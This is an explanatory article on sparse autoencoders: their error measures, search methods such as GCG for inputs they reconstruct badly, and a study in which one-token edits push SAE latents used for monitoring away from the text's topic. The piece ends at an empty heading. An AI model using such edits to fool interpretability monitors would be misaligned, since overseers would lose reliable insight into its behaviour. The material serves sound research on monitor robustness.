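# Searching for inputs that a sparse autoencoder reconstructs badly

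## What a sparse autoencoder does and how its errors are measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal state of a larger one, called the base model, which is usually a language model. The base model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every layer it holds a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The activation's coordinates are hard to interpret because a single one may be large for several unrelated kinds of text. An SAE rewrites the activation as a short list of active units, called latents, many of which match something a person can name, such as a language or an emotion. It then rebuilds the activation from the list. The rebuilt vector differs from the original by a little on some inputs and by a lot on others. Researchers can search for inputs with large errors by altering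 text or by altering the activation directly.

As of late 2026, researchers use SAEs to inspect and monitor models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes finding latents that are active in transcripts of worrying behaviour and using them as probes on other transcripts. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAEs to detect machine-written text. The transcripts that matter most for monitoring may well be unusual or written to evade detection, and a low average error on ordinary text is weak evidence that an SAE will reconstruct them well.

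### Encoder and decoder

Write the activation as $x$. The encoder multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function that turns most of the results into zeros. The decoder multiplies what is left by a second matrix and adds another bias. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for comparing SAEs, give the standard form:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

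ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The vector $h$ has one entry per latent. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction in activation space for one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus the bias. Only the latents that are not zero, called the active set, contribute to the sum. Dictionaries hold far more directions than the activation has coordinates. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

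In an example small enough to check by hand, the activations are two-dimensional unit vectors, so a single angle describes each one. Three latents, A, B and C, have unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. The encoder and decoder share these directions and have no biases, and only the largest latent may stay active. The encoder's raw value for a latent, called its pre-activation, is the cosine of the angle between the input and that latent's direction.

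For an input at 0 degrees, the three pre-activations are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The SAE keeps latent A with value 1, and the decoder returns the input unchanged. For an input at 60 degrees, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. A and B tie, and whichever one the SAE keeps, the reconstruction is half as long as the input and points 60 degrees away from it.

### Training, and three ways to keep the list short

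An SAE learns its matrices and biases from a large sample of activations. For the ReLU version the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$. The second is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and fewer nonzero latents. Training has to hold the dictionary directions at a fixed length, usually one. Otherwise it could lower the penalty by halving every latent and doubling every direction, without changing the reconstructions.

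The penalty on values also makes the SAE underestimate them. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) calls this shrinkage. It occurs even on the easiest input in the small example. With the input at 0 degrees and only latent A active, the loss is $(1-h)^2 + \lambda h$, which is lowest at $h = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE picks the correct latent but the loss is lowest when its value is 0.9 instead of the correct 1, because lowering the value slightly reduces the penalty more than it increases the error.

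Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether with TopK:

$$h = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_E\,(x - b_D)\big)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the squared error. The three-latent example is a TopK SAE with $k = 1$. The drawback of TopK is that every token gets the same number of latents, so a full stop gets as many as a token that carries much more information.

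JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$, which the SAE learns:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta)$$

Here $z$ is the pre-activation and $H$ is a step function, one above the threshold and zero below it. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the threshold's purpose with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, though sometimes above zero, when the concept is absent. A plain ReLU lets those small positive values through as false alarms. Lowering the bias would remove them but also reduce every genuine value, whereas a threshold leaves the genuine values unchanged. The training loss is the squared error plus $\lambda\|h\|_0$, where $\|h\|_0$ is the number of active latents. That count does not change when a threshold moves by a tiny amount, so ordinary gradient training cannot use it to adjust the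 threshold. *Jumping Ahead* instead estimates the gradient from pre-activations close to the threshold.

The choice of rule matters most on awkward inputs, such as the earlier input at 60 degrees. With the same three directions, TopK with one latent gives a squared error of 0.75. A plain ReLU keeps both A and B at 0.5. Their sum points in the right direction but has half the right length, so the error is 0.25. A JumpReLU with every threshold at 0.6 keeps nothing, so its reconstruction is the zero vector and the error is 1.

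### Measures of reconstruction error

In the one-latent example, let $\delta$ be the angle between the input and the nearest latent direction. The reconstruction is the input's projection onto that direction, and the missing part has length $\sin\delta$, so the squared error is $\sin^2\delta$. No input lies more than 60 degrees from a latent, so the squared error never exceeds $\sin^2 60^\circ = 0.75$.

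| Input angle | Active latent | Its value | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15° | A | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 30° | A | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 45° | A | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 60° | A or B (tie) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If all angles are equally common, the average error is

$$\frac{3}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/3}\sin^2\delta\;d\delta = \frac12 - \frac{3\sqrt3}{8\pi} \approx 0.29$$

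A raw squared error means little without a scale, since some layers have much longer activations than others. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) supplies one. It divides the SAE's total squared error by the error of a lazy rival that always predicts the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

The FVU is zero when the reconstruction is perfect and one when it is no better than always predicting the mean activation. Many papers report explained variance, which is one minus the FVU. In the example, the mean activation is the origin and every activation has length one, so the denominator averages 1 and the FVU is also about 0.29.

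Real SAEs have similar values. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for this measure to their GPT-4 SAEs, and it gives about 0.34 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, 128 of them active. With 128 active latents, the formula never gives a value below about 0.18, however many latents the SAE has in total. One explanation they offer is that activations contain some unstructured noise.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compute the measure differently, with the variance of the error in the numerator instead of its mean square. An SAE whose error was the same vector on every token would get a perfect score under their version but a lower score under the formula above.

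Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, so it compares only their directions and equals 1 when those match. The ReLU reconstruction at 60 degrees has a cosine similarity of 1 and a squared error of 0.25, because it points in the right direction but is too short. Doubling the length of the input at 60 degrees raises the one-latent SAE's squared error from 0.75 to 3 and leaves the cosine similarity at 0.5. A search for large squared errors may therefore just find long activations. Gao and colleagues avoid this by scaling every activation to length one before they compute errors.

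L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over tokens. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. Reconstruction error should be reported with L0, because more active latents make reconstruction easier. Even so, an SAE can have low error and low L0 without being informative. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent and still be useless for interpretation. For example, with 360 latents around the circle, one per degree, the worst squared error falls below 0.0001 and L0 is still 1, but the latents are just a list of angles.

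### What the error does to the base model

These numbers don't measure how the error affects the base model's later computation. Suppose the SAE keeps latent A for the input at 60 degrees, so it reconstructs (0.5, 0.87) as (0.5, 0). This is the largest error in the example, but it has no effect if later layers use only the horizontal coordinate, whereas it removes all the information they need if they use only the vertical one.

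For the behavioural measure, researchers run the base model on text, swap the activation for its reconstruction partway through, let the remaining layers finish, and record how much worse the model predicts the next token. They measure this as the rise in cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Jumping Ahead* uses this rise as its primary measure of fidelity.

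An older convention turns the rise into a percentage called loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's loss, $H^*$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ is the loss with the activation set to zero. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the activation damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Their 16-million-latent SAE recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but with the SAE in place the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The increase in loss, $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$, is harder to misread because it doesn't depend on the zeroed baseline.

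### Averages and worst cases

Papers nearly always report these measures as averages over a large sample of text. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about two million in total, and excluded padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens. In a sample that large, a thousand very badly reconstructed tokens hardly change the mean.

In the circle example, the mean error can be far below the worst error. With all angles equally common, the mean error is 0.29, the median is 0.25, a tenth of inputs exceed 0.65, and the maximum is 0.75. The mean is a poor guide to the worst case, but it is high enough to suggest a problem. Suppose instead that 99 per cent of inputs fall exactly on the three latent directions, in equal shares, and the other 1 per cent fall midway between neighbouring latents. The mean error and the FVU of the same SAE drop to 0.0075, but its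 worst error is unchanged, and one input in a hundred still loses three quarters of its squared length. Training pushes towards this arrangement, since an SAE lowers its loss fastest by reconstructing the common inputs well.

Some papers report more than the mean. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* gives the standard deviation and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for its measures, with the minimum and maximum where relevant. But even a maximum covers only the inputs in the sample, and finding worse ones takes a search. That search also has to be limited to activations that some text can produce. If no text ever puts the base model's activation at 60 degrees, the error there has no practical consequence.

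### Large error and misleading latents

People who use SAEs mostly look at the latents and their labels, and seldom at the reconstruction. An SAE can therefore fail them by losing a large part of the activation, or by having latents that mislead them, either firing when the labeled concept is absent or not firing when it is present. A blind spot is a recurring kind of input that causes either failure.

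Suppose latent A in the example represents "French" and latent B represents "legal text". The directions at 0 and 120 degrees add up to the direction at 60 degrees, so the input at 60 degrees represents a French contract, with both concepts present in full. The one-latent SAE activates only one of the two latents, so the error is large and the active set is misleading. A small change in the input can also switch the active latent, from "French" at 59 degrees to "legal text" at 61 degrees.

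If we add a fourth latent at 60 degrees, for French legal text, the contract has zero error, but neither "French" nor "legal text" fires on it. Somebody who counts French documents by checking latent A will miss every French contract, and no measure of reconstruction error will show this. Karvonen and colleagues describe the same pattern in real SAEs and call it feature absorption. Their example is a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95 per cent of such words but fails on an arbitrary 5 per cent, because more specific latents fire instead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that the information is absent.

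The error can also be large when no latent is misleading. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate that the dictionary does not cover, and an input has 0.6 along "French" and 0.8 along the new coordinate. Latent A fires correctly, but the squared error is 0.64, all of it from the new coordinate, for which the SAE has no latent.

Reconstruction error is easier to search for than a misleading latent, because measuring it takes only the activation and the SAE. A computer can therefore score millions of inputs without anyone interpreting them. Detecting a misleading latent also takes a label for the latent and an independent judgement of whether the labelled concept is present, and the label itself may be wrong. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every "stop" still earned a high interpretability score. Under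 that description, the unit would seem to fail when it didn't fire on a plain "stop", although the fault was in the description.

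## How to search for the inputs with the largest error

A search that alters the activation $x$ directly looks for

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{A}} \; r(x), \qquad r(x) = \frac{\|x - \hat{x}(x)\|_2^2}{\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of activations the search may try, for instance all those whose length falls in the range seen on ordinary text. The score $r$ is the FVU of a single token. The search over text looks for

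$$\max_{t \in V^n} \; r\big(x(t)\big)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary, $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens, and $x(t)$ is the activation on the prompt's last token at the SAE's layer. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that many SAE studies use, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. That makes about $10^{54}$ prompts of ten tokens, so a search can only sample them.

As of December 2026, no published study seems to search over text with a language-model SAE's reconstruction error as the objective. In the closest study, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) instead replace a single token to change which latents are active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also targets latents, using a language model to help write texts that switch a latent on or off misleadingly.

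Earlier work attacked the reconstructions of other autoencoders. *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders* (2016) describes altering an image so that the autoencoder reconstructs a completely different one. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) is closer to a search for large errors, because it uses repeated gradient steps to raise the reconstruction error on every input feature except one. The inputs in both papers are continuous numbers, unlike text.

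### Large errors are easy to find among activations

Take an input with active set $S$, and consider only changes that leave $S$ as it is. Let $D_S$ hold the decoder columns of the active latents, $E_S$ their encoder rows and $c_S$ their encoder biases, and let $b$ be the decoder bias. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, subtract $b$ before encoding, and in that form the reconstruction is

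$$\hat{x} = D_S\big(E_S(x - b) + c_S\big) + b$$

This is an affine function of $x$, meaning a matrix times $x$ plus a constant. It holds for ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU alike, because all of them leave the values of active latents unchanged. Subtracting it from $x$ gives the error:

$$x - \hat{x} = (I - D_S E_S)(x - b) - D_S c_S$$

The product $D_S E_S$ has rank at most $|S|$, because $E_S$ reduces the activation to $|S|$ numbers. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 coordinates, so with 50 active latents, $E_S$ maps at least 2,254 independent directions to zero. If we move the activation by a vector $v$ along one of these directions, the active latents and the reconstruction stay the same, so the error changes by exactly $v$.

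This continues until another latent switches on. In the three-latent example, latent A is active at (1, 0). Moving straight up to $(1, y)$ leaves latent A at 1 and gives an error of $y$. Latent B's pre-activation is $-0.5 + 0.87y$, which exceeds A's once $y$ passes 1.73, on the 60-degree line. At that point the squared error is 3, three quarters of the activation's squared length.

How far one can go in a real SAE depends on its encoder, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose an SAE had 16,384 latents, as many as the narrower SAEs that Google DeepMind has released for Gemma 2, with random unit directions in 2,304 dimensions. The latent best aligned with a random $v$ would have a cosine of only about 0.08 with it, so its pre-activation would rise by about a twelfth of the distance moved. Latents that did switch on would recover little of $v$, and even the 50 best aligned would leave more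 than four fifths of its squared length in the error. A trained dictionary concentrates on directions that ordinary text uses, so it probably covers an arbitrary direction less well than a random dictionary does.

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole SAE as a piecewise affine function made up of these maps. Each active set has its own region of activation space, normally the interior of a convex polyhedron. Within a region the squared error is a convex function of $x$, so it is largest at the edge, either where the active set is about to change or where $x$ reaches the maximum length the search allows. The activations with the largest errors are therefore often ones where a small change would also alter which latents are active.

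Budd and colleagues also note that TopK and JumpReLU reconstructions jump at the borders between regions, while ReLU reconstructions do not. In the JumpReLU version of the small example, where every threshold is 0.6, latent A drops below its threshold as the input turns from 53 to 54 degrees. No other latent becomes active, so the squared error jumps from 0.64 to 1. The gradient at 53 degrees does not reflect this jump.

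A random direction is therefore almost all that is needed to find an activation with a large error. Real SAEs lose far less than four fifths of the variance on ordinary text, which suggests that text seldom moves activations far in such directions. It is harder to determine whether any text can move them that far.

### Answers that are large for uninteresting reasons

A search with a carelessly chosen score will find uninteresting inputs. For example, if the score is raw squared error, an unrestricted search over activations could keep increasing the error indefinitely by making $x$ longer.

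One remedy is to start from a real activation and limit the size of the change. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, derive a bound that shows how much such a limit achieves. If the SAE is Lipschitz with constant $L$, meaning that its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input, then a change $\delta$ gives

$$\|x' - \hat{x}(x')\| \le \|x - \hat{x}(x)\| + (1 + L)\,\|\delta\|, \qquad x' = x + \delta$$

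They use the inequality to study pruning, which deletes some of the base model's weights and so shifts its activations, but it applies to any shift. It does not apply to a TopK or JumpReLU SAE at the border of a region, where a tiny shift can add a fixed amount to the error.

The length problem also occurs in text. In many language models a few tokens, often including the first, have "massive activations", ten to a hundred times longer than any other token's. The SAEs in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reconstruct them badly. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the squared error. A search for raw error there would find these tokens and little else. The paper's remedy is to drop every token whose squared length exceeds 20 times the layer's median. This removed at most 0.4 per cent of tokens in four of the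 five models and 0.9 per cent in the fifth. The exact cutoff hardly matters, because a wide gap in length separates these tokens from the rest.

Dividing by a measure of each token's size also helps. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) instead divides all activations by one number, their root-mean-square length. This makes errors comparable between SAEs, but it doesn't change the relative lengths of activations, so a search can still favor long ones just because they are long. The score $r$ avoids this by dividing each token's squared error by its activation's squared distance from the mean. However, an activation very close to the mean can score highly with a negligible error because its denominator is tiny. Setting a minimum value for the denominator prevents this.

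A ratio can also hide errors. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models and found that 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component. Their SAEs reconstructed that direction almost perfectly. On Qwen-2.5-7B the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of all variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside the direction unexplained. For a token with a massive activation, $r$ could be close to zero even if the SAE lost everything specific to the text. Delisle and Tan therefore also measure error with the dominant direction removed. Let $P$ be the matrix that removes it and $m$ the floor. A score for single tokens that follows their measure is

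$$s(x) = \frac{\|P(x - \hat{x})\|_2^2}{\max\big(\|P(x - \bar{x})\|_2^2,\; m\big)}$$

The search also needs a rule about position. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a marker that opens every text has the same activation whatever follows. If that marker has a large error and the search scores a prompt by its worst token, every prompt may get the same score. Leaving out the first position solves this, and in some models it also removes the massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that leaving it out cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 per cent to 3 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7 per cent, because massive activations also occur at later positions, so it is safer to use the cutoff on length as well.

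Engels and colleagues kept only tokens after position 200, because earlier work had found that SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) suggests this is because every training text contributes its opening tokens, and there are far fewer possible short openings than long ones, so the SAE trains on the same short sequences again and again. SAEs therefore usually do well on tokens as early as those in a 20-token optimised prompt, and comparing the prompt's error with the error on the 800th token of an article would understate how unusual the prompt is. Researchers could avoid this by comparing tokens at the same position, or by placing the optimised tokens after a few hundred tokens of fixed ordinary text.

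### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A search over text has to replace whole tokens because a token can't be changed gradually into another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to suggest replacements and then tests them. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find strings that make chatbots comply with harmful requests.

A language model turns each token into a vector, its embedding, by looking up a row of a matrix. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) explains that this lookup is equivalent to multiplying the matrix by a vector with a one in the token's place and zeros everywhere else. Unlike the lookup, the multiplication can be differentiated with respect to that vector, so one backward pass through the model gives the derivative of the score, $g_{i,v}$, for every position $i$ and every vocabulary token $v$. Replacing the current token $t_i$ at position $i$ with $v$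 should change the score by roughly $g_{i,v} - g_{i,t_i}$. For 20 positions and Gemma 2's vocabulary, one pass gives more than five million estimates.

The estimate would be exact only if the score were linear in the embeddings, so GCG treats it as a way of drawing up a shortlist. The score can be anything that has a gradient. In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024), it is the similarity between a prompt and an image. With the normalised error $s$ as the score, the loop is:

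1. Start from a prompt of $n$ tokens, either random or written by a language model. Run the base model as far as the SAE's layer, apply the SAE to the last token's activation, and compute $s$.
2. Run a backward pass from $s$ to the input to get $g_{i,v}$ for every position and every token.
3. At each position, list the $k$ tokens with the largest values of $g_{i,v}$, leaving out special tokens.
4. Make $B$ copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's list.
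5. Run the base model and the SAE on all $B$ copies and compute the true $s$ of each. Reject any copy whose activation breaks the length rule, and any whose tokens change when a program converts them to text and back, since nobody could type it.
6. Make the best remaining copy the new prompt, and go back to step 2. After $T$ rounds, return the best prompt from any round.

*Talking Nonsense* (2024) uses GCG to make models produce chosen outputs. It sets $n$ to 20, $k$ and $B$ to 256, and $T$ to 1,000, so it scores 256,000 prompts. A search for SAE errors could use less compute per prompt, because it needs to run only the layers up to the SAE.

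The exact scoring in step 5 matters more for an SAE than for most targets because it includes the jumps in error where latents switch on or off. With the active set held fixed, the gradient of the squared error is $2(I - D_S E_S)^{\top}(x - \hat{x})$, which leaves out those jumps. Li and colleagues also choose the winner from a shortlist by exact score. Their score counts the latents that two active sets share. A count has no useful gradient, so they use a smooth substitute to make the shortlist. Reconstruction error doesn't need a substitute because it has a gradient everywhere except where latents switch on or off.

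Cardoso and colleagues tested the shortlists using the activation of one latent in Gemma 2 2B as the score. They ranked tokens by the gradient's estimate and recorded which replacements improved a prompt. Tokens near the top improved it barely more often than tokens further down, although a few of them gave much larger gains. The estimates also tended to be too low for punctuation and formatting tokens. They are probably noisy for reconstruction error too, since the gradient passes through the same base model, but nobody seems to have measured this.

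GCG can also get stuck, because it makes the single replacement that looks best in each round and can reach a prompt that no single replacement in the batch improves. When Cardoso and colleagues started several runs from the same prompt, the best and worst final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest value found in a large dataset. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, ran an extended version of GCG 60 times on one neuron of the model Pythia-12B, starting from different random prompts. The highest activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. To counter this, they discarded all but one of the current prompts every 30 rounds and continued from the one they kept.

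One GCG run therefore gives little information about the worst case. The error on any prompt it finds is a lower bound on the maximum error, but a run that finds no large error does not show that the SAE reconstructs every input well. A researcher who reports a worst-case error should give the number of runs and the spread of their results.

### Random prompts and ranked corpora

GCG usually outputs gibberish that mixes scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. An SAE trained on ordinary text may reconstruct any gibberish badly, in which case a high score after 1,000 rounds owes little to the optimisation. Random prompts are the natural control for this. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) compares GCG with random search in attacks on language models. Its version of GCG adds ten tokens to the input and scores 128 replacements per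 round. The random search draws up to 500 sets of ten tokens, runs the model once on each, and keeps the best result.

Those 500 draws take about as many forward passes as four rounds of GCG, so the comparison matches the number of added tokens but not the amount of computation. For SAE errors, matching the number of scored prompts would be fairer. Even then, random search improves slowly. If the scores of random prompts were normally distributed, the best of a thousand would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only about 4.9. If GCG found much higher scores with the same number of prompts, the gradient and the accumulated replacements would have to be responsible.

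A corpus search runs the base model and the SAE over a large sample of ordinary, unmodified text and ranks the tokens by reconstruction error. Because the search uses only real text, every failure it finds occurs naturally. Engels and colleagues had the data for such a ranking, about 247,000 activations kept from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each, but they used it to study how predictable the errors are.

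Scanning a dataset also takes little compute. The settings in *Talking Nonsense* involve about 5.1 million tokens of forward passes, enough to score about 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Thompson and colleagues observe that optimisation needs more compute for each new target, while one scan of a dataset covers thousands of neurons or latents at once. One scan can also cover many SAEs, because a single pass through the base model supplies activations for every SAE trained on it.

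A corpus can miss rare inputs. If a kind of input with a large error makes up one token in a million, a sample of 247,000 tokens has a 78 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Thompson and colleagues used optimisation to find rare inputs that activate a neuron that responds to phrases such as "for example". They found that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", which a scan would have found only in a large dataset. They also found combinations such as "i.e. for example", which people almost never write and which activate the neuron more than either phrase alone.

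These results suggest ranking a corpus first, then running random prompts, then running GCG from both random prompts and the worst passages in the corpus. Starting from the worst passages would show how much of the remaining error GCG can reach by replacing a few tokens of real text. Adding a penalty on improbable wording to GCG, as Thompson and colleagues do, could keep the results closer to ordinary language.

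### Three tests of natural occurrence

If GCG finds a prompt with a very high score, the prompt's importance to someone who uses the SAE on ordinary text depends on how it relates to such text. A researcher can check this in three ways.

An optimised prompt's error is not unusually large if many ordinary tokens, at similar positions and with the same exclusions, score at least as high. If none of $N$ independent tokens does, the true share of ordinary tokens that score this high is below about $3/N$, with 95 per cent confidence. For 247,000 tokens this limit is about one in 82,000, though the real limit is higher because tokens from the same passage are not independent.

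A researcher can check whether an optimised prompt lies in the same region as ordinary text by looking for ordinary tokens with a similar activation or a similar set of active latents. Two ordinary tokens will seldom have exactly the same active set, because with 16,384 latents and 50 active there are about $10^{146}$ possible sets. A more useful measure is the share of active latents in common, which Li and colleagues use in their attacks. The researcher would find the ordinary token that shares the most latents with the optimised prompt, then compare that overlap with the highest overlap between a typical ordinary token and any other ordinary token. Distance between activations can be used in the same way.

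Optimised prompts may often fail this test. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025), simple classifiers that used only part of the activation could distinguish optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy. But a classifier needs only one reliable difference, such as odd punctuation. The activation from an optimised prompt could differ in that way and still contain the same badly reconstructed component as the activation from a natural sentence, so the error vectors are worth comparing as well as the activations.

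Whether ordinary text fails for the same reason needs a separate check, because two inputs can have the same error and the same active latents but fail for different reasons. In the three-latent example, where only one latent may be active, an input at 45 degrees between the horizontal and vertical axes activates latent A and has a squared error of 0.5. An input with 0.71 along latent A and 0.71 along a third coordinate that the dictionary does not cover also activates A and has a squared error of 0.5. If the SAE could use both A and B, with the best possible values, it would reconstruct the first input exactly, but the squared error on the second would still be 0.5.

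The tests can give different results. If ordinary text reaches the same error as the optimised prompt but never the same region, the SAE has equally bad failures elsewhere that the search missed. If ordinary text fails for the same reason but never as badly, the prompt exaggerates a natural weakness, much as "i.e. for example" exaggerates how Thompson and colleagues' neuron responds to ordinary phrases. The prompt is still useful because the cause may be easier to identify in an extreme case.

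To test whether two texts have high error for the same reason, a researcher has to experiment on both. Thompson and colleagues identify the tokens that matter to a neuron by trying 32 replacements at each position and recording how far the neuron's activation falls. The same procedure works with reconstruction error. If it shows that most of a prompt's error comes from a few fragments of Thai, the researcher might suspect that the dictionary has no latents for Thai. If that is right, ordinary Thai sentences should also have high errors, in similar directions, and their English translations should not. If the SAE reconstructs ordinary Thai sentences well, the cause is something else about the prompt, perhaps the sudden change of script.

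## Changing one token to change the latents

Li and colleagues used GCG to search for inputs that change an SAE's latents, rather than inputs that it reconstructs badly. By replacing or adding a single token, they could usually push most of a sentence's strongest latents out of the top group, often without changing what a reader would say the sentence was about. They conclude that latents may be ill-suited to monitoring models unless researchers find a way to clean them up. Their results are good evidence that anybody who can insert a token can control much of what the latents show. They are weaker evidence that the SAE is at fault, because the token also changes the base model's activation, and a different activation should have different latents.

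### Concept overlap

The study treats robustness as a condition for trusting a latent's label. If the label is "stalking", a trivial edit to a request for help with stalking should not turn the latent off. To measure robustness, Li and colleagues ask how far the latents can change when the text may change by only one token, and they compare texts by their concept overlap. Let $I_k(t)$ be the $k$ latents with the highest values on text $t$. The overlap of two texts is

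$$O(t, t') = \frac{|I_k(t) \cap I_k(t')|}{k}$$

It is 1 if the texts have the same top $k$ latents and 0 if they share none. The order and size of the values within the top $k$ don't matter. Fixing $k$ keeps the two sets equal in size, which is useful for JumpReLU SAEs because their number of active latents varies from text to text.

Let $N(t)$ be the set of texts that differ from $t$ by one token, and let $u$ be an unrelated text. The study's two kinds of attack look for

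$$\min_{t' \in N(t)} O(t, t') \;\;\text{(untargeted)} \qquad\qquad \max_{t' \in N(t)} O(t', u) \;\;\text{(targeted)}$$

An untargeted attack moves the latents away from those of the original text, in any direction. A targeted attack moves them towards those of $u$. Li and colleagues ran both kinds by replacing a token and by adding one at the end, then repeated everything with a single latent as the target, for eight settings in total.

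The base models are Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU and the Llama SAE uses TopK. The SAEs for the two larger models have about 131,000 latents each. Each of four datasets supplies 200 pairs of unrelated texts: harmful requests from AdvBench, headlines from AG News, extracts from film reviews in SST2, and sentences about art and science that ChatGPT wrote for the study.

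Every text ends with the words "The previous sentence is about", and the SAE reads the activation on the last token. A language model's activation partly encodes its prediction of the next word, which in the middle of a text may have little to do with the topic. After "is about", the next word should name the topic. The SAE also never reads the activation on the altered token, so the edit affects the SAE's input only through information that later tokens take from earlier ones.

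The shared ending makes unrelated texts look more alike. Two sets of 100 latents drawn at random from 131,000 would share less than 0.1 per cent of their members on average, but the paired texts in an earlier version of the study shared 31 per cent of their top latents in the art and science data and 33 per cent in AG News. So an overlap of about 30 per cent is normal for two sentences on different subjects.

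### How the search chooses a token

Concept overlap has no useful gradient, because it stays constant until one latent overtakes another. To build GCG's shortlist, Li and colleagues instead use a smooth substitute, the cosine similarity between the two texts' full lists of latent values. They seem to take these values before the SAE sets most of them to zero, since they report some ranks above 90,000 and nearly all latents would tie at zero after that step. They then choose from the shortlist by concept overlap itself.

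Scoring by the true overlap matters because cosine similarity can select the wrong token. Suppose an SAE has four latents with values 5, 3, 2 and 0 on some sentence, and $k$ is 2. One replacement token changes the values to 5, 2.4, 2.6 and 0. The cosine similarity to the original is 0.99, but the third latent is now larger than the second, so the overlap is a half. Another token changes the values to 2.5, 5, 2 and 0, which lowers the cosine similarity to 0.86 but leaves the overlap at 1. An untargeted attack using only cosine similarity would choose this second token, even though it keeps the same two latents on top.

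For a single latent $j$ with value $z_j$, the shortlist uses

$$\log \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

and the final choice uses the latent's rank among all latents. The logarithm rises whenever latent $j$ gains on the others. It therefore gives a usable gradient even for a latent that is far from active, whereas the latent's final value would be stuck at zero.

With the settings that the earlier version recommends for single latents, the search shortlists 300 tokens, scores 100 texts per round and stops after ten rounds. It therefore tests at most 1,000 texts, which is small compared with the number of tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary. Li and colleagues expect longer runs to do better.

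### What one token changed

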